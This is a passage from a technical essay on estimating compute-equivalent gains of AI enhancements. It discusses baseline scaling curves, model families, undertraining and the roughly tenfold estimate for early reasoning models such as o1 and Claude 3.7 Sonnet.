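So five or six sizes are a reasonable target if the scores scatter as much as these do and the matching model falls within the range of sizes. Four would be enough for a family with half the scatter or twice the slope, because the factor of 4.4 would shrink to its square root, 2.1.

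### Where to add measurements

Training the enhanced model several times is often the improvement that takes the least compute. If Boizard and colleagues had trained four 1.5B students with traces, using different random seeds, and averaged their scores, the 1 under the root would become 1/4 and the factor would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. This assumes the scatter comes from random variation between training runs. Averaging over seeds can't remove noise caused by the choice of test questions, which are the same for every run, or correct a curve of the wrong shape.

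Training several unenhanced students of the same size with different seeds also shows how much scores vary by chance, without relying on a fitted curve. If the seeds agree to within a point and the line still misses their scores by four, the line is wrong. With only one student per size, nobody can tell whether the 1.5B student's low score is due to chance or a real bend in the curve.

The spacing of the sizes matters most in an extrapolation. The last term under the root is only 0.07 for the 1.5B student, so a wider range of sizes would barely narrow the interval, but it is 1.76 for the 14B student, more than the other two terms combined. Adding one unenhanced 32B student, a size that exists in the Qwen2.5 family, would cut the approximate factor for the 14B student's gain from 5.4 to 3.3, if the slope and scatter stayed the same. It would also test the line much closer to the matching model,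 which matters more than narrowing the interval.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a few well-separated sizes are far more informative than many close together. The study measured pretraining loss in models of 4 to 268 million parameters. When the same law was fitted to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because small sampling errors grew with distance. With benchmark scores, sizes can only usefully be spread so far, since very small models may sit on the flat floor of an S-shaped curve. Once that limit is reached, extra sizes are better chosen so that their scores fall on either side of the enhanced score.

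### Pooling runs into one curve

If there are several runs at each size, one can fit a curve to each set of runs and average the gains, or fit a single curve to all of them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fitted a single curve in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They built language models with removable modules for sensitive subjects such as virology, and wanted to know how much removing a module reduces a model's knowledge of its subject. Their measure, the compute ratio, is the share of an ordinary model's training completed when it had the same loss as the model without the module.

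To calculate it, they recorded the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training, pooled the measurements from three seeds, and fitted

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Inverting this gives s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀, the number of steps at which the ordinary model reaches loss L. They report that one pooled fit is more stable than three separate ones, whose fitting noise would have widened the error bars.

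Roland and colleagues also use the curve for the denominator, converting the ordinary models' final losses to steps instead of using the actual number of steps, so that a bias in the fit affects both halves of the ratio and cancels. The same shortcut inflated the 1.5B student's gain, but it is more defensible here because they average the final losses of three runs where they have them, so any remaining gap from the curve is more likely to be misfit than chance.

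Their error bars, as they acknowledge, show how much the modular models vary between seeds but leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, because all the seeds share one curve. Pooling makes a baseline steadier, but the interval for a compute-equivalent gain should still include the baseline's remaining error. One way to include it is to resample the runs at random many times, refit the curve each time, and measure how much the gain varies.

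### Unfinished checkpoints

The 100 measurements in each of those runs came from one model size at different stages of training. Developers often save checkpoints during training, and these may seem usable as extra points on a baseline curve because a checkpoint saved after a tenth of the training has used a tenth of the compute.

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is usually a worse model than one whose training was planned to end at that point. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run, and this reduces the loss. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate before measuring cut the squared error of the law's predictions for the largest model by 98 per cent, though the law was recognisable without this step. A baseline curve fitted to unfinished checkpoints is too low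 everywhere except at its end, so it needs too much compute to reach the enhanced model's score, which makes an interpolated gain too large.

Checkpoints also mix the effects of model size and training data. A large model stopped early has been trained on little text for its size, while a compute-optimal model with the same compute would be smaller and trained on more. The checkpoints of one run also share a random seed, data order and settings, so 100 of them provide much less information than 100 separate models. Entering n = 100 in the formula would give an interval that is much too narrow. Bhagia and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using checkpoints only to relate loss to accuracy, a step that does not involve compute.

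### Tuning the small models

Every calculation so far assumes that each unenhanced score shows what a model of that size can do. Lourie and colleagues found that for very small models this takes far more searching than most researchers do. They trained models with many randomly chosen configurations, meaning combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and kept the best at each size. They then fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on larger ones:

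| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no law visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | clearly visible, but weak at extrapolation |
| 256 | accurate |

Small models are harder to tune because fewer configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger. Spending the same tuning effort at every size leaves the small models further from their best achievable loss.

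If the small models score too low, the fitted baseline is too steep, and adding more sizes won't average out the error. Gains read off beyond the largest model then come out too small, while those read off between the sizes come out too large because the line starts too low and reaches the enhanced score only at a higher compute.

Careful tuning at small sizes takes little compute. When parameters and training data grow together, compute grows with the square of the size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. They also show that errors at the outermost sizes distort an extrapolation more than errors in the middle. On the Qwen2.5 line, one extra point for the 14B student would raise the prediction at 93B by a full point, compared with only 0.2 for the 3B student.

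Someone who downloads a finished model family can't retune its pretraining but can still choose the fine-tuning settings. Boizard and colleagues chose their learning rates by grid search, trying a set of values and keeping the best. A poor learning rate for the 1.5B student without traces could still explain its low score, and a few more fine-tuning runs at that size would test this with little compute.

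## How much does the answer depend on the model family?

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on two model families, Google's PaLM and a series from Anthropic, and got very different results.

The PaLM scores came from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the technique. PaLM 62B with chain-of-thought prompts outscored PaLM 540B without them on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a set of mostly easier arithmetic problems, so the gain is at least 540/62, or about 9. Davidson and colleagues gave the same figure for a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, the 8B model with the prompts beat the 540B model without them, a gain above 67. Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller.

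For Anthropic's models, their two-point line from 52B to 175B gave much lower figures:

| Benchmark | Gain at 52B |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2 |

An eighth benchmark, AQuA, gave the meaningless 0.05.

### Tasks, method and models

The two estimates differ in tasks and method as well as models, so comparing them alone can't show how much the model family matters. Wei and colleagues tested arithmetic, common sense and symbol puzzles. Lanham and colleagues, who supplied the Anthropic scores, used multiple-choice tests, some of which left little room for improvement. Their 175B model scored 96 per cent on ARC-Easy without reasoning. AQuA is the only benchmark in both studies, but it doesn't help because PaLM's unenhanced score also falls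 with size there, from 25.6 at 62B to 25.2 at 540B.

Drawing the same kind of two-point line for PaLM removes the difference in method. Wei and colleagues also tested the same prompts on LaMDA, an earlier Google family, so we can change the family and keep everything else the same. The next table gives the gain for two models of nearly the same size. The lines run from 68B to 137B for LaMDA and from 62B to 540B for PaLM. The LaMDA column assumes that both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens.

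| Benchmark | Task | LaMDA 68B | PaLM 62B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | multi-step arithmetic | 9 | 200 |
| MAWPS | mostly easier arithmetic | 1.3 | 10 |
| ASDiv | varied arithmetic | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| SVAMP | reworded arithmetic | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Sports | plausibility of sentences | 38 | 250 |
| Date | working out dates | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| StrategyQA | questions needing several facts | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| SayCan | plans for a robot | 1.9 | 1.8 |
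| CSQA | common sense | 1.3 | 1.6 |

PaLM's high gains remain high with a fitted line. The gain on MAWPS stays near 10, and the gain on GSM8K rises to 200 because the pair comparison at 62B could not give more than 9. But on ASDiv, StrategyQA, SayCan and CSQA, PaLM's gains are between 1.6 and 2.9, close to the Anthropic range. Much of the original contrast therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

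The gain also depends on the model family. LaMDA's gain is lower than PaLM's on seven of the nine benchmarks, though two of those seven, GSM8K and Sports, are too noisy to count. On GSM8K, LaMDA's unenhanced score rises by only 0.8 points between the two model sizes, about one standard error. On Sports, it rises by 4.3 points, but reordering the examples in the prompt alone shifted the larger model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points.

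MAWPS is a better test, since both families improve clearly with size. The prompts added 18.5 points to PaLM 62B, and PaLM's line also rises by 18.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. They added 9 points to LaMDA 68B, whose line rises by 71 points per tenfold increase, for a gain of about 1.3. Even if LaMDA had improved by the same 18.5 points, its gain would have been only 1.8. Most of the difference therefore comes from the slope of the baseline. Sigmoids through the same scores give similar gains, 10 for PaLM and 1.4 for LaMDA, so the choice of curve doesn't explain the difference.

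Wei and colleagues suggest that the prompts help most when the task needs several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is fairly flat. A flat curve also inflates any enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, so the measure exaggerates most on the benchmarks where the prompts work best.

### Undertrained and overtrained models

Davidson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to PaLM 540B, which was trained on too little data for its size. An undertrained large model scores lower than it should for its compute, which makes the baseline curve too flat. This inflates the estimate of how much compute an unenhanced model needs to match an enhanced one, and therefore the compute-equivalent gain.

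The two-point formula from earlier, r^(Δ/δ), gives the size of the effect, where r is the compute ratio between the two unenhanced models. Suppose PaLM 540B did only as well as a compute-optimal model with a third of its compute. The effective ratio between it and the 62B model would then be r/3, or 2.9 instead of 8.7. The gain would fall from 200 to 14 on GSM8K, from 10 to 3.1 on MAWPS and from 2.9 to 1.7 on StrategyQA. That much undertraining could explain a large part of PaLM's high figures, though 14 is still far above any gain in the Anthropic table.

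Davidson and colleagues expected Anthropic's models to be less undertrained, mainly because the study appeared well after researchers had revised their advice on splitting compute between model size and data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its models balanced the two much better.

An overtrained small model causes the opposite error, making the gain come out too low. It has used more compute than its score required, so scores appear to rise more steeply with compute between it and a larger model than they would between compute-optimal models. Recent families tend to have this problem. The table below applies a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere, that the compute-optimal number of tokens is about twice the square root of the compute in FLOP. The Llama figures use the compute estimates in Epoch AI's benchmark data.

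| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute-optimal tokens (trillions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.78 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 0.78 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 | 12.3 | 1.3 |

The model furthest from compute-optimal, in relative terms, is the largest one in PaLM but the smallest one in the Llama families. If Llama 3 8B only does as well as a compute-optimal model with half its compute, and the 70B model is compute-optimal, a measured gain of 5 should be about 8. If both models waste the same share of their compute, the errors cancel. Comparing a gain from PaLM with one from Llama 3 could therefore make the newer enhancement look weaker than it is.

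Longer pretraining can also change how much an enhancement adds. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same post-training recipe to checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and scored them on writing step-by-step instructions. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a checkpoint with a tenth of the pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points across the checkpoints. If heavily trained small models respond this strongly to reinforcement learning, the larger improvement could offset or even outweigh the bias from the steeper baseline.

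A better baseline would treat model size and training data separately. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did not share one curve of score against compute on most tasks, and that loss predicted their scores better than compute did. Bhagia and colleagues' formula, which gives loss as a function of parameters and tokens, could therefore correct for over- and undertraining. One would find the loss that corresponds to the enhanced score, then the combination of size and data that reaches that loss with the least compute. This method requires runs with several token counts at each size, which most released families don't include.

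### One curve through many families

If one family has too few sizes, an obvious remedy is to borrow models from others. Lifland and colleagues did this for HumanEval, fitting a sigmoid to models from GPT-Neo to GPT-4:

score = 100/(1 + exp(−1.16(x − 3.60))).

The fitted constants match the data if x is the base-10 logarithm of compute minus 21, which puts the midpoint at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the sigmoid's value for each model.

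| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | HumanEval score | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6 × 10²¹ | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.5 × 10²² | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.1 × 10²² | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.6 × 10²² | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 21.7 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 29.9 | 30.9 |
| Inflection-1 | about 10²⁴ | 35.4 | 33 |
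| GPT-3.5 | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 48.1 | 41 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 26.2 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 79 (average of four reports) | 69 |

PaLM 540B and GPT-3.5 were trained with similar amounts of compute, but one scored 26.2 and the other 48.1. On the fitted sigmoid, going from the lower score to the higher one takes nearly 7 times as much compute. This difference between two families is as large as many of the gains in the 2023 survey, even though no enhancement is being tested.

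Now suppose an enhancement raised LLaMA 13B from 15.8 to 26.2. Its gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Compute at a score of 26.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, which has that score | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 33 |
| Line through the four LLaMA models | 7.7 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Sigmoid through all the models | 5.1 × 10²³ | 6.8 |

The LLaMA line rises by 11.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and it has to be extended only slightly to reach 26.2, since the 65B model scored 23.7. The other two results are harder to defend. The enhanced 13B model would outscore LLaMA 65B, which used 7.2 times as much compute as the 13B model, so the gain within the family must be above 7.2. The sigmoid's estimate of 6.8 is too low because the curve overestimates LLaMA 65B's score by about three points.

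Part of the figure of 33 comes from PaLM's weakness at programming rather than from the enhancement. Llama 2 outscored PaLM with about a third of its compute, so the pair rule would assign a gain above 3.1 to a model with no enhancement. Comparing GPT-J with LLaMA 7B would give another such gain, above 2.7. Comparing unenhanced models this way is an easy check on any cross-family estimate.

The estimated gain is too high if the larger comparison model comes from a weaker family, and too low if it comes from a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues' gain of 1.7 for majority voting on GSM8K is probably too low, because its baseline compares LaMDA with PaLM, a stronger family. The same improvement gives a gain of 2.3 when the slope comes only from PaLM 62B and 540B, both using chain-of-thought prompts.

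### What differs besides compute

Families also differ in data, architecture, instruction tuning, test format, release date and contamination (test questions that leaked into the training text). For closed models, the compute figure may be a guess.

Data and architecture can make a large difference even between models from one company. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Epoch AI recorded 21 per cent for DeepSeek LLM 67B and 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V2, which was released four months later and trained with only about a quarter more compute. The newer model used a different architecture, with 21 billion parameters active at a time, and was trained on four times as many tokens. Across the models in the data, scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a 21-point gain would take more than 50 times the compute.

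Some of that difference may reflect the test's format, since 21 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI notes that some models with less compute do worse than chance because they fail to follow the question format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that less demanding formats reveal abilities in smaller models, and earlier in training. OLMo 7B, an open model, improved more slowly at completing analogies early in training when it had to produce the answer than when it could choose between options. Changing the format can therefore change the baseline's slope, even for the same models and questions.

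Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, can also affect the slope. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that instruction tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for 68B and 137B models but reduced it for models of 8B and below. For models like these, a baseline curve fitted to instruction-tuned models would be steeper than one fitted to plain pretrained models, and would give a lower gain.

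Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores at a given compute were fairly stable across release dates on four of their six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics. They also found that plain pretrained models from different families often scored lower than models with less compute. Contamination could raise newer models' scores on an old public test, though they found no clear sign that it had done so for frontier models on the 2025 AIME competition.

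Estimates of compute for closed models can be very rough. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of more than 5. Its figure for the Chinese model GLM-4 relies on a speculative parameter count and could be off by a factor of 10 either way. Such errors also affect the baseline for early reasoning models, which is a curve fitted to OpenAI's models. It is also unclear whether the compute for Gemini 1.5 Flash should include that of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google trained Flash partly on Pro's outputs.

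The effect of the enhancement also varies with the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compares eighteen post-training runs that started from two 1.5B models in the Qwen line. Runs from the same starting model mostly improved on the same rarely solved competition problems, but the correlation between the two starting models' improvements was only 0.25. A gain measured on one family may therefore come from different problems than a similar gain on another.

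### Orca and Toolformer

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that two of their estimates mixed families. One was for Toolformer, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 175B, which had about 20 times its compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so they put the gain above 20. For question answering, the comparison model was OPT 66B, from a third family, and the lower bound was 7. Both bounds include any advantage that came from GPT-J's data and training rather than from the tools. Comparing plain GPT-J with the same larger models would show how much of the gap existed before the fine-tuning.

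The other estimate, for Orca, is weaker. Orca is a 13B LLaMA model fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT used between 4 and 24 times Orca's compute and took the geometric midpoint, about 10, as the gain. In their LATS calculation, they put GPT-3.5's compute at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using that figure for Orca would have given a gain of 24.

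OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold conversations. A model without this enhancement might have needed more compute to match Orca, in which case the estimated gain is too low. However, Orca's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the models that generated its training explanations, which would make the estimate too high. The survey's "about 10" is a reasonable summary of how much smaller Orca was than the model it matched, but it is a poor measure of how much pretraining the explanations replaced.

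### One family or many

A single family gives a cleaner comparison but often has too few sizes to estimate the slope precisely. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B scored 45 and 51 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a slope of 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute with a standard error of 5.6. At that slope, an enhancement that added 10 points would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 14, but slopes one standard error higher or lower would put the gain at 5 or at more than 1,000. The mixed-family slope of 12 gives a gain of 6.8 and looks far more reliable. But if the models with the most compute also tend to be the newest, part of that steeper slope may come from better data and training methods. In that case the estimate of 6.8 is too low, and adding more models of the same kind won't correct it.

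A compromise is to fit parallel lines, with a separate height for each family and a shared slope. This removes constant differences between families and still uses every model to estimate the slope. It fails when the slopes differ, as they do for PaLM and LaMDA on MAWPS.

The best choice is usually one family with at least four or five sizes, if the enhanced score falls within their range, with a second family as a check. Mixed curves are more useful for describing progress across the field than for measuring one enhancement. Any published estimate should state:

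- the family and sizes in the baseline, with the compute and training tokens of each model
- the fine-tuning and prompts used with and without the enhancement
- the enhanced model's compute, since, as Gundlach and colleagues stress, a single multiplier holds only at one reference level
- a range for any compute figure that is itself an estimate
- the result on a second family, if scores exist

For chain-of-thought prompting on MAWPS, that would mean reporting both the compute-equivalent gain of 10 for PaLM 62B and the gain of 1.3 for LaMDA 68B, and noting that PaLM 540B was trained on about a quarter of the compute-optimal number of tokens.

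## What has the method shown about reasoning models?

Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1.

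### The August 2025 estimate

Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute. To calculate a reasoning model's gain, they found the compute at which the curve reached that model's score and divided it by the compute of the non-reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting) had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, and on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (an imitation of the AIME competition). They had no mock AIME score for o1-high. Across the three tests, the gains were on the order of 10.

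These gains come on top of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, at least on GPQA Diamond, because Epoch AI told the models in its published results, including GPT-4o, to think step by step. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20 per cent more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Ho and Berg also compared the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models had larger gains on the mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models had larger gains on MATH.

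Ho and Berg chose these three tests because they had the most data for them. Of all the benchmarks on which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model, about 10 per cent showed essentially no improvement, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, for example, where models have to identify where a photograph was taken. Scores on most benchmarks rose by more than 5 points, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks.

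Ho and Berg also suggested that the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so this comparison depends on scale.

### Training or longer answers?

Users can switch Claude 3.7's extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg could calculate its gain over Claude 3.5 in each mode. They attributed the gain without extended thinking to reasoning training. They then divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it to get the part due to longer thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. Because gains multiply, if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each part is a gain of about 3.2 times.

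Dividing one gain by the other cancels Claude 3.5's compute, which is the denominator of both, and leaves the ratio of two compute values read off the same curve. An error in Claude 3.5's compute then affects the result only by changing the curve.

The split still needs two assumptions. The first is that Claude 3.7 without extended thinking differs from Claude 3.5 only in its reasoning training, although Anthropic described it simply as an upgraded version. The second is that switching off extended thinking removes the effect of longer answers. It doesn't, because Claude 3.7 still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 with extended thinking off. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

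Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same data to compare the models at equal output length. Like Ho and Berg, he used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model. For each test, he fitted a straight line to Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of output length and extended it back to the length of Claude 3.5's answers. He attributed the gap between the line and Claude 3.5's score at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to inference, the compute spent producing answers.

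The last column of the table converts Ord's shares into compute-equivalent gains, assuming a total gain of 10 and a log-linear baseline.

| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers | Training gain × length gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 2.4 × 4.2 |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 1.5 × 6.7 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 1.2 × 8.3 |

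Ord disagrees with Ho and Berg mostly over how to count the two- to threefold increase in answer length that remained with extended thinking off. On MATH level 5, Ord found that answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in length, so doubling or tripling the length adds 6 to 9 points. Ord attributes those points to inference. Attributing them to training, as Ho and Berg do, raises training's share of the 34-point improvement from 18 per cent to between 34 and 44 per cent, which is not far from an even split.

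Ord's figure for the mock AIME is the least secure. Claude 3.5's answers were shorter than any of Claude 3.7's, so the line has to be extrapolated to shorter answers. It falls towards zero, where scores must level off. If the line falls too low, the gap above the base model is too small and understates the boost from training. Ord acknowledges that using a straight line accounts for some of the 92 per cent, but the boost from training remained much the smaller part with every sigmoid he tried instead.

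Ord's percentages also don't show that Claude 3.5 could have made most of the improvement just by writing more, because neither analysis includes a run of Claude 3.5 with answers 30 times as long. Ord thinks reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra length productively, so without the training much of the "inference" share might disappear too.

### Two questions about cost

Ho and Berg asked how much more pretraining would match the combined effect of reasoning training and longer answers, while Ord asked how much of the improvement would remain without the longer answers. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 can therefore be correct even if nearly all of it depends on longer answers.

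The difference matters because the two routes increase training and inference compute by different amounts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much compute to train as their base models but, for most of the headline results, 30 times as much to run. With ten times the pretraining compute, a compute-optimal developer would divide the increase between model size and data, making the model about √10, or 3.2, times larger. Each answer of the same length would then take about 3.2 times as much compute, compared with 30 times for the reasoning model.

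Ord also allows a rough check on the size of the gain. He cites two estimates that scaling up inference 1,000 times has about the same effect as scaling up training 100 times. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in output is equivalent to using 30^(2/3), or about 9.7, times the training compute. This agrees well with Ho and Berg, but it's weak confirmation because one of the estimates comes from programs that play board games, the other dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and the calculation leaves out the boost from training.

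The gain also changes as developers add more reinforcement learning. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference. At the exchange rate above, that is equivalent to only about 2.1 times the pretraining compute. The increase was still worthwhile between o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was such a small part of training that scaling it up tenfold may have raised total training compute by only about a tenth.

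Some researchers object to calling all longer output inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* limits the term to gains that come from raising an AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. This objection is stronger for newer models that take on larger tasks. On a fixed test like GPQA Diamond, the human cost doesn't change, so answers that are 30 times as long are inference scaling by either definition.

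### How solid are the compute figures?

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and marks the figure as low-precision. To get such figures, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid of score against compute for each of several benchmarks, using models of known compute. It then read off the compute at which each curve reached the closed model's score, the same step that produces a compute-equivalent gain, and took the median.

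When Epoch AI tested the procedure on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If GPT-4o took 2.2 times more or less compute than estimated, and the matching compute stayed the same, the gain of 9 would become about 4 or 20. But the matching compute would also shift, because GPT-4o helps determine the baseline curve.

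The calculation is also circular, because GPT-4o's compute figure is itself derived from benchmarks. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for its database of models, says analysts should exclude such figures when they study how benchmarks depend on compute. Dropping GPT-4o from the curve would satisfy this rule, but calculating the gain over GPT-4o would still require dividing by its compute.

How the models are paired adds more uncertainty. Ho and Berg considered it very possible that OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. In that case, the gain for o3 includes any improvements GPT-4.1 had already made over GPT-4o, and overstates the effect of reasoning training. The same applies to Claude 3.7 if Anthropic changed more than the reasoning training.

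Other model families didn't provide enough evidence to settle the question. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Ho and Berg lacked compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek had also partly trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, on the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training and the measured gain from V3 to R1 would be too low. The controlled comparison of Qwen2.5 students avoids these pairing problems, but it tests fine-tuning on another model's traces rather than the reinforcement learning used to train o1.

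### Why a steep baseline lowers the gain

Ho and Berg fit their curve as if the GPT models differed only in compute. OpenAI was also improving its data and methods, so the curve overstates the effect of compute. Ho and Berg point out that this risks underestimating the gain from reasoning.

A log-linear baseline shows why. Suppose that with fixed methods, each tenfold increase in compute adds b points. Between the oldest and newest models in the series, compute grows by a factor c, and better methods make each unit of compute worth a times as much. The score then rises by b log₁₀(ac) points, but the chart shows only the growth in compute, log₁₀ c. The fitted slope is therefore

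b × log(ac)/log c,

which is steeper than b whenever a is above 1. A steeper line needs less extra compute to reach the reasoning model's score. Correcting for this gives

true gain = measured gain^(1 + log a/log c).

If compute grew 30-fold while methods improved tenfold, the exponent is about 1.7, and a measured gain of 9 corresponds to a true gain of about 40. If compute and methods contributed equally, the exponent is 2 and the true gain is 81. A tenfold improvement in methods over about two years is plausible, because one of the estimates listed by Epoch AI is that pretraining methods improve threefold per year. The confidence interval for that estimate is wide, though, from 1.5 to 64.

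The GPT series shows signs of this steepening. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI recorded 33 per cent for GPT-4, 43 for GPT-4 Turbo and 49 for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo took about 5 per cent more compute than GPT-4, yet it scored 10 points higher, a difference of about two and a half standard errors.

The next table shows how much the baseline matters for a 24-point improvement, the total for Claude on GPQA Diamond in Ord's analysis. It uses straight lines instead of Ho and Berg's sigmoid and, like Davidson and colleagues, puts GPT-3.5's training compute at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last row uses the slope that Denain (2025) reported across many model families in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*.

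| Baseline | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Gain for 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 62 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 15 | 40 |
| Many families, above 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 | 100 |

On MATH level 5, Denain found a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, Claude's 34-point improvement on the test would also imply a gain of 100, the top of Ho and Berg's range. Even that slope may be too steep, because newer models in the data outperformed older ones trained with the same compute. This bias probably lowers the estimate of 10, but doubtful pairings could raise it, and the published data aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

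### How the estimate became "10x"

Within two months, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reinterpreted the figure to mean that reasoning techniques could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. As an illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and match a model with $200 million of pretraining, with $2 million of post-training in each case.

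This treats compute needed as compute saved, but the two are equal only if the gain is the same at both scores. It also extends a result from three science and mathematics tests to overall performance, and from GPT-4o to the larger GPT-4.5. A footnote keeps two of the original qualifications, that the data are limited and that the result depends on the benchmark. Ho's February 2026 survey of software progress for Epoch AI makes a more careful claim, listing a gain of roughly 10 for early reasoning models on benchmarks like GPQA and MATH.

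Ruiloba Portilla (2026) brought the figure into the debate on regulating training compute with *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team had proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²². Ruiloba Portilla examined whether developers could get around such limits by using more compute to generate answers.

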